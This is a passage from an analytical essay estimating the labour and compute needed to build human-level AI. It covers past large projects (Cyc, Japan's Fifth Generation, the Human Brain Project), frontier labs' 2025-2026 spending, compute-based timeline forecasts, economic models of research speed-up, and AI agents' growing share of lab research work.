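The early choice of design caused two problems. To keep hundreds of processors busy, the researchers adopted a version of logic programming without the automatic search for solutions, which is what makes the method attractive for AI. They then had to rebuild that search on top, and the machine never quite suited its intended uses. Meanwhile, ordinary microprocessors got faster every year, so customers had little reason to buy a special computer for logic. The ministry changed course only when the ten years were up. Its next programme, Real World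 Computing, gave much more attention to pattern recognition and neural networks.

### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram had been modelling small pieces of rat brain in Lausanne since 2005, and he said a simulation of the whole human brain was possible within a decade. In 2013 the European Commission chose his proposal as one of two "flagship" programmes worth up to €1 billion each. The programme promised medical benefits and brain-inspired computers and robots, but it was never mainly an AGI project. It cost about €600 million, of which the EU paid roughly €400 million. Around 500 researchers at well over a hundred institutions worked on it. If all of them had worked full time for the ten years, the total would be 5,000 person-years.

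Markram planned to collect data on cells and their connections and build a simulation of the brain up from them. Many neuroscientists objected that the field had too little of this data, and that copying a brain in a simulation isn't enough to explain it. In 2014 the leadership dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the core of the programme, and hundreds of scientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott. A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt reported in March 2015 that the project had raised unrealistic expectations and called for new management. The small executive group around Markram lost control, cognitive neuroscience came back, and the project turned towards shared tools.

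The project's main product was a set of tools, including a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, and two unusual computers that imitate networks of neurons. One group also built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and took them into a clinical trial. Nobody simulated a human brain. When the project ended in 2023, neuroscientists still disagreed about whether the tools were worth the price or whether the money had gone to too many loosely connected groups.

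### Size, design or target

Shortage of effort is the weakest explanation for why any of the three programmes fell short. Cyc's staff wrote their million axioms with less labour than they had allowed for the second phase, and multiplying the labour by twenty did not bring the system any closer to learning by reading. ICOT finished its machines. The Human Brain Project got about 60% of the billion euros it had hoped for, but the other 40% would not have given it a theory of what to simulate.

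The main fault of Cyc and the Fifth Generation seems to have been their design. Both relied on explicit logic to try to build a machine that understands ordinary language. Others have since built such machines by training on text, so the goal was reasonable, though probably out of reach on 1980s hardware with any design. The Human Brain Project's problem was more its goal. Nobody had agreed how to tell whether a simulated brain was a good one, so no amount of work could have shown that the project was finished.

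In all three cases the planners estimated reasonably well the work they could list, such as encoding paragraphs or connecting processors, but they had no estimate for the step that was supposed to turn these parts into intelligence. Cyc's estimate of 150 person-years covered typing in knowledge, after which the system was meant to learn to read. The 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc don't show how much labour human-level AI needs, because they went into one design that didn't get there, and another design could need far less or far more. They are a reason to be less confident in Goertzel's estimate of 165 person-years for a toddler-level AI, which also assumed that the assembled parts would work.

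We can learn less from these three cases about whether concentrating effort helps. They are well known partly because they were so large, and many small, independent projects from the same years also failed to produce human-level AI. None of the three had exclusive authority. Lenat hoped Cyc's size would lead other researchers to build on it, but few did, even when Cycorp gave part of it away between 2002 and 2017. Researchers working on statistics and neural networks carried on elsewhere, so his mistake, if it was one, wasted only one company's effort.

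Pooling money behind one design does seem to affect how soon a project can change course, and that depended on who could object. The Human Brain Project spent public money that many outsiders in its field also wanted, and they forced a change within a year and a half. ICOT's funding had an end date, so Japan's government had to decide what to do next after ten years. Cycorp was funded by contracts, with no debt or outside investors. Its customers paid for narrower services, and nobody else was in a position to ask when the system would start to read.

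## What do the leading laboratories use now, and how far do they say they have to go?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it grew at a steady percentage rate, its staff worked roughly 4,400 person-years over those 21 months, more than twice what Cyc used in nearly forty years. The total includes salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so it overstates the research labour. Labour is also no longer the main expense of such a company.

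### What the laboratories use

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and can be sued over false statements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026. Its later figures, for the third quarter, come from Sacra, an investor-research site. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so outsiders know its accounts mainly from leaks. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited results for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified them. The total below comes from Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), a Hungarian article that relays the Financial Times. OpenAI's headcount comes from Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), which gives no source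 for it.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of much larger companies, so it is hard to tell what share of the parent company's chips each one uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates these shares from power disclosures, financial filings and studies of data centres. In the table, "official" means the company published or filed the figure, "reported" means the press obtained it, and "estimated" means outsiders calculated it.

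| Measure | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | About 5,300 (September 2026) | Official, via EconoTimes |
| OpenAI's staff | About 4,000 | Reported, origin unknown, Infobae |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | $18.8 billion (first nine months of 2026) | Official, via Sacra |
| OpenAI's total costs | About $34 billion (2025) | Reported, via Világgazdaság |
| OpenAI's planned compute | About $50 billion (2026) | Official, via Epoch AI |
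| OpenAI's power capacity | 1.9 gigawatts (end of 2025) | Official, via Epoch AI |
| Chips in use, counted as Nvidia H100s (end of 2025) | OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million, SpaceXAI 0.62 million | Estimated, Epoch AI |
| Largest AI data centre | SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, about 946 megawatts (September 2026) | Estimated, Epoch AI |
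| Largest known training run of 2025 | xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Estimated, Epoch AI |

The chip estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have been ahead. Estimates of training compute are rougher still, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer publish the figures for their main models.

OpenAI's costs have risen well above the 2025 total. It lost $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. That implies costs of about $21 billion for the quarter.

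Staff counts are hard to compare across companies. Epoch AI notes that many OpenAI employees do support jobs whose equivalents at Google may not count as AI staff, and that companies differ in how much they outsource. Headcounts also exclude the work that software agents do. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI puts this work at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

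Author lists on model reports show the same growth. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, its 2023 report on GPT-4 credited about 280 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 named more than 3,000. Nobody can calculate person-years from these lists, because a contributor may have worked on the model for two years or two weeks, and laboratories differ in how generously they give credit.

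### From salaries to computers

Goertzel's 2010 budget was $4.29 million a year for staff and $0.71 million for hardware and an office, so he planned to spend at most 17 cents on computers for every dollar on staff.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $2.84 on computers for every dollar on staff. That ratio is about seventeen times Goertzel's. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic uses part of its compute to serve customers and Goertzel had none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the compute spending went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is still $1.88 for every dollar spent on staff, including the sales force.

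The shift would look larger if staff had not become so expensive. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees in 2025, or about £2.3 million ($3.1 million) each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That is some 24 times what Goertzel allowed per person. About a third of OpenAI's spending was cash wages, and nearly all the rest was shares. Anthropic also pays heavily in shares. Its stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so the rest of its personnel bill was at most $1.25 billion, and its compute cost at least seven times that.

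Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.863 billion, or about $107 million a day. Goertzel's five-year budget would have paid for less than six hours of compute at that rate.

The leading laboratories now reserve computers years ahead, whereas a planner in 2010 could reasonably assume that anyone with money to hire programmers could get them. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its compute.

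### Experiments cost more than the final run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the training runs that produced its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released. People often quote the price of a model's final training run as the cost of building it, which leaves out this other spending.

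Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, and had published enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year, about 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. OpenAI's share was 9.6%. The estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

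The compute used in a model's final training run can be a misleading guide to the total used to develop it. OpenAI released both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5's final run used less compute. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

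This spending pattern is evidence about whether AGI is a matter of engineering or discovery. A company with a settled design would put most of its compute into building it. The laboratories put much of theirs into finding out what works, which looks more like a search, though among variants of one basic design. They can test many variants at once. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalent chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

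### The case for small teams

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, raised $20 million for Keen Technologies in 2022, a little less than Goertzel wanted for building an artificial toddler, and hired only a handful of researchers. Carmack has argued that the program for artificial general intelligence will probably run to tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write, and that it needs only a few more insights, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope. Even if he is right about the program, he could still need a great deal of money. The code that trains a language model is already short compared with an operating system, and most of the cost comes from running it repeatedly. By 2025 Keen had shown work on programs that learn Atari games as they play, including one that operates a physical joystick.

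Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It had only about 20 employees when it raised $2 billion in 2025, bringing its total funding to around $3 billion. Sutskever argued that year that the company was closer to its rivals than the totals suggest, because they spend much of their computing on customers and products, and it had neither. This was a good argument about 2024, when OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute. But in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $1 billion a month on training, research and internal use, excluding what it spent on customers. At that rate, $3 billion would last about three months. Safe Superintelligence has not published results that would let anyone judge whether better ideas make up the difference.

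The Chinese company DeepSeek is a better test because it has published results. Its December 2024 report on the model DeepSeek-V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million. This covered 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips running for about eight weeks, or 2.788 million chip-hours priced at $2 each. The model performed about as well as the best American models of a few months earlier, whose developers had spent far more.

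DeepSeek's report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the design. The figure also excludes the salaries of the roughly 200 people listed as authors. If the final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the full compute bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million. That's still cheap, but DeepSeek also needed chips, and buying 2,048 of them would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

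Some of DeepSeek's saving came from invention. Epoch AI credits it with new techniques for using memory and for training models to reason, and argues that a shortage of chips pushes a company to try risky ideas that save compute. A company about to start a run many times larger has more to lose if such an idea fails. But followers also save money because the leaders have already paid to find out what works. Followers can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, study the leaders' models or train on their output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. DeepSeek's low cost shows that a modest team can get close to the frontier soon after somebody else reaches it. If human-level AI needs results that nobody has yet obtained, a project would have no leader to learn from, so the relevant cost is that of being first.

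### Turning compute into a date

Many forecasters start from compute instead of staff. They estimate how many operations training a human-level system would take, how fast the cost of those operations will fall, and how much somebody will be willing to pay. Their forecast is the year the cost drops below that amount.

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final training run by multiplying the chip-hours it needs by the hourly price of a chip. An H800 chip can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If a run of 10^27 FLOP gets 30% of that speed and a chip costs $2 an hour, the run takes about 940 million chip-hours and costs $1.9 billion. Their ranges of 15% to 35% of the chip's peak speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour would put the cost of the same run between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion.

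Suppose that a human-level system would need 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, and that nobody will pay more than $10 billion for a run. The run would cost $1.9 trillion, about 190 times that limit. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to a third each year, the cost falls to about a quarter each year and the run becomes affordable in just under four years. If algorithms improve only as fast as computing gets cheaper, it takes more than nine years. If the system needs 10^33 FLOP, the two times become about nine years and 22 years. Nobody knows how much FLOP is needed, and that number affects the result more than any other in the calculation.

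In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate from biology how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her low-end estimate was the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP (10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds). Her high-end estimate was the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. Most of her other estimates, based on how neural networks learn, fell in between. She weighted these possibilities, assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years for a while, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

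Her spending assumption has held up fairly well. With the chip speed and price used above, Grok 4's run would have cost about $0.9 billion. She was too cautious about algorithms. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Using that rate in her model brings the date forward a good deal. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

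The biological part has been a worse guide. The largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP by 2022 without producing human-level AI, so matching a brain's lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. No run has approached the higher estimates, so this doesn't refute them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the comparison was never informative, because machines don't use computation the way brains do and somebody still has to find the right method. The compute-based approach handles that objection only by assuming that enough compute will make the method easy to find.

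Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the approach in 2023. In his model, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the research, which produces better AI and attracts more investment. He defined the start of a takeoff as the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and the end as the point when it could automate all of them. His best guess was that full automation would require 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the time, and his median estimate of the time between the two points was about three years.

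Nobody can yet test his main result, because nobody measures the share of all cognitive tasks that AI could readily do. The feedback he modelled seems to have begun. According to Mint, Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. But writing code is only one part of research, and the company kept hiring. GPT-5 fits poorly with models like his, since it improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run.

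### The forecasts now

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an "automated AI research intern", running on hundreds of thousands of chips, by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even an automated AI researcher might be unable to do many other jobs. Világgazdaság reports that OpenAI's own projections allow for it to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030.

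Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its summary in *Our latest work*. The test covered only one small research institute's work, but it is the kind of work a remote worker does, and little time remains for Anthropic's forecast to come true.

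The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", which is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI reaches superhuman coding by early 2027. In December 2025, the group released a new model that forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

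The group had changed its mind partly because of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland now assume that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a forecast that extends the trend to projects lasting months cannot yet be checked against reliable measurements.

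The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. Its median expert forecast 2050 and its median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record at prediction, forecast 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's definition of AGI is far more demanding than that of an automated coder, which could account for several years of the gap with Kokotajlo, though hardly all twenty. The institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

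Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found his own company, disagrees with the laboratories about the method. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves and plan with that knowledge, and that predicting text will not teach them to do so. If he is right, dates forecast from computing power mean little, because they assume a method that can't reach human-level intelligence at any scale. Language models have improved faster since 2023 than most sceptics expected, which is some evidence against him. But he claims that the method will stop short of human level, and a laboratory could refute that only by building a human-level system from language models.

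## Would more people, or AI agents, make the work go faster?

Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years. Six hundred could have finished in five only if the larger team lost no time to coordination or duplicated work. The more time a team loses to these as it grows, the less hiring can shorten a project.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's main line of computers in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than a thousand people at the peak. It was still late, and it didn't perform well until several releases after the first. He concluded from this that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now called Brooks's law.

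When new people join, somebody has to divide up the work again, and experienced staff have to stop their own work to train them. Everybody also has more colleagues to keep up with. If each of n people has to coordinate with every other, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people, 1,225 for fifty and 19,900 for two hundred.

If keeping up with one colleague takes ten minutes a week, each person in a team of fifty needs about eight hours of a 40-hour week for this, and the team gets about 1,590 hours of other work done. In a team of two hundred, each person needs about 33 hours for it, and the team gets less done, about 1,370 hours.

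A project with two hundred people doesn't need all of them to coordinate with one another. Brooks recommended small teams, each built around one very good programmer with helpers, an idea he took from his IBM colleague Harlan Mills. With twenty teams of ten, only the twenty leaders need to coordinate across teams, which makes 190 pairs. But this works only if the job splits into twenty pieces that don't depend much on one another, and people still searching for a design may not know what the pieces are.

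Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It is about late projects, where newcomers don't have time to contribute more work than their training takes up. A newcomer who takes up three months of a colleague's time is still well worth adding to a project with five years left. In a long effort like AGI, the time spent on coordination matters more than the time spent on training. So does duplicated work, which Brooks didn't emphasise, because researchers working at the same time often try the same things.

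### How economists model research

Economists combine these losses into one number, λ. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, progress per year equals L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of the technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI by taking A as algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a given ability needs half as much training compute.

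The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, and the lower λ is, the less extra researchers help. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found β above zero in nearly every area they studied. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years.

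If a project would take 50 people eight years, or 400 person-years, quadrupling the staff to 200 would multiply its speed by 4^λ. The project needs the same total progress either way, so β does not affect the comparison.

| λ | Speed with 200 people | Duration | Person-years | Staff needed to finish in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 2 years | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 years | 800 | 200 |
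| 0.2 | 1.3 times | About 6 years | About 1,200 | 1,600 |

Adding staff leaves the total person-years unchanged only when λ is 1. When λ is 0.2, halving the duration takes 32 times the staff and raises the total from 400 to 6,400 person-years. If λ were 0.5 for Turing's project, finishing in five years would take 6,000 people and 30,000 person-years.

β matters when the planner has misjudged the distance. With β at 1 and a constant staff, A rises by the same amount each year. Going from 1 to 10 takes nine units of time and going from 1 to 100 takes 99, so a team that needs a hundredfold improvement instead of a tenfold one will take eleven times as long.

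The evidence for any particular λ is poor. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that estimates of how patenting responds to research spending ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6, but a patent can cover a breakthrough or a trivial change, and firms differ in how readily they file. Bloom and his colleagues used λ = 1 for their main calculations. Tom Davidson set it at 0.7 in his 2023 takeoff model, largely by judgement.

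AI's own history doesn't settle the question either, because we can infer only the ratio of λ to β from a period of steady growth. When researchers and technology both grow at constant rates, the growth rate of the technology equals λ/β times the growth rate of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the ratio at about 1. That fits λ = 1 and β = 1, but also λ = 0.2 and β = 0.2. With four times the staff, the project would take two years under the first pair of values and six under the second. To tell the two apart, we would need a laboratory that suddenly changed its headcount and nothing else, but laboratories that hire quickly are usually buying chips quickly too.

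### When researchers wait for computers

Jones's model has only one input, people, while the leading laboratories now spend more on computers than on staff. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is above 1, people can largely make up for missing computers, and if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other. Suppose people and computers contribute equally to the 400-person-year project at the start, and the project then quadruples its staff without buying any more computers.

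| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 200 people | Duration | Person-years | Greatest possible speed, however many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 times | 3.6 years | 710 | No limit |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 years | 800 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 5 years | 1,000 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.25 times | 6.4 years | 1,280 | 1.26 times |

An elasticity of 1 gives the same answer as λ = 0.5, even though this version assumes no duplicated work or time lost to meetings. So a project that speeds up less than hoped when it hires more people may be short of computers rather than badly organised.

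Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, so how far the companies shifted their spending gives some indication of how readily one replaces the other. The two were substitutes in their basic model, but complements when they allowed for useful experiments having to get bigger as the leading AI models do. Data on four companies over a decade are too limited to show which model is right, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive.

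Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can answer questions about large models. If they can, more or better researchers could learn much more from a fixed stock of chips by testing ideas on small models, stopping failing runs early and choosing their experiments more carefully. But some improvements may show up only at full scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for the first, largest stage of training improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models and only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues work out an extreme case, in which a project that stops buying computers eventually stops improving, however good its algorithms. But they also suggest that laboratories had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small computers, because they expected bigger ones every year, and that such algorithms might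 turn up if somebody looked.

An episode at OpenAI is slight evidence that the company is short of compute. In August 2026 it restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. Those experiments may have been worth less than the ones they replaced, since anyone with idle chips will find something to run.

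Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could test this by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, it could instead use AI agents as the labour, or ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Large teams and large grants

A bigger staff may also do a different kind of work. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans scored more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from −1 to 1. To score a paper, they took the number of later works that cite it but none of its sources, subtracted the number that cite it together with its sources, and divided by the number that cite either the paper or its sources. A score near 1 means the paper has in effect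 replaced the work it built on, while a score near −1 means it has extended that work.

Small teams scored higher than large ones. Between a single author and a team of fifty, scores fell by about 70 percentile points for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. The pattern also held among papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so it isn't only that original people prefer to work alone.

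Alexander Petersen and colleagues dispute the measure in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025). Papers have longer reference lists than they used to, and later authors are more likely to cite something on a longer list, which lowers a paper's score regardless of its content. In their reanalysis, team size had a very small effect, which turned positive from about eight authors upwards. The original finding may survive in a weaker form, but the figure of 70 percentile points is not a sound basis for planning a laboratory.

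AI has at least one such example in the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Eight people at Google introduced it in a 2017 paper, and teams of hundreds and later thousands developed it. But the eight had the computers of a very large company, so the example is better evidence for small teams than for small budgets.

Studies of research funding and group size are also consistent with λ below 1. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie followed researchers funded by Canada's main science council in three fields. Researchers with more money had slightly more papers and citations, but fewer per dollar. Those whose funding rose did not reliably do better afterwards. In *Research Groups: How Big Should They Be?* (2015), Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker studied 398 British research groups in the life sciences and found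 that doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. They calculated that funding more small groups would produce more papers unless a junior researcher cost less than a fifth as much as the head of a group.

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health used findings of this kind to propose limiting each scientist to the equivalent of about three of its standard grants. Scientists objected that the analysis counted papers and citations as if they were discoveries, and that it penalised expensive fields and collaborations. The agency dropped the proposal about a month later.

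They had a point, since all these studies compare people whom funders had already chosen to treat differently. The studies are also of limited use for planning an AGI project, because a biology budget split ten ways funds ten working laboratories, while the budget for a large training run split ten ways leaves every team unable to do the run. Smaller grants look better while the open questions are cheap to test and worse once a project has to train something large, and a single project may include both kinds of work.

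### Agents as research staff

AI projects can now add labour by running AI agents as well as by hiring people. These agents are programs built on language models that work through a task for minutes or hours, and they do much of the routine work at the leading laboratories. A laboratory can start a thousand of them in an afternoon. Most of the published numbers about them come from the laboratories themselves.

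OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to every human workday dates from mid-August 2026. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, in which an agent might do a person's week of work or produce nothing usable. The ratio therefore shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

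Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Anthropic's own models did the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says the public should be able to follow such figures, but outsiders cannot yet check them.

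According to AP (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent group, benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also relayed METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

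Anthropic's doubling looks small beside the number of agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. If that many ran around the clock for a year, they would work as many hours as 130,000 full-time people. The company had also hired thousands of staff and added many chips, so the agents don't account for all of the doubling. Either an agent's hour is worth far less than a person's, or the extra labour is running into the limits described above, or probably both.

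Researchers' own impressions of the benefit may also be unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but it isn't clear that people have got better at judging their effect.

### What agents can't yet finish

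Agents do best when their results can be scored. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in one Anthropic experiment, nine agents closed 97% of a measured gap on a research problem, while two people had closed 23% of it in a week. The agents could try something, check the score and try again.

Most research has no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been hard on rival answers to their own questions.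 Still, the agents failed at choosing what to try and interpreting the results, which fits OpenAI's finding that its researchers delegate little planning.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues studied a company outside the laboratories after it imposed a "2x" mandate. AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests, the proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they are merged. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewed much of the rest. AI-written changes took 22% longer from start to finish than others, after adjusting for size and author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8%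 more rounds of review.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Those with the most autonomous agents recorded 180% more changes to their code. They started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, MIT Sloan reports, and total use of apps on four large marketplaces did not rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At that elasticity, if the two counted equally, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26%, as in the last row of the table on computers. Research differs from releasing software, but both have steps that people still do by hand.

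Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If coding is 60% of the work and becomes ten times as fast, the remaining 40% takes as long as before, and the whole job takes 46% of the original time. Even instantaneous coding would only reduce that to 40%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Decoder relays that human code review has become the bottleneck there.

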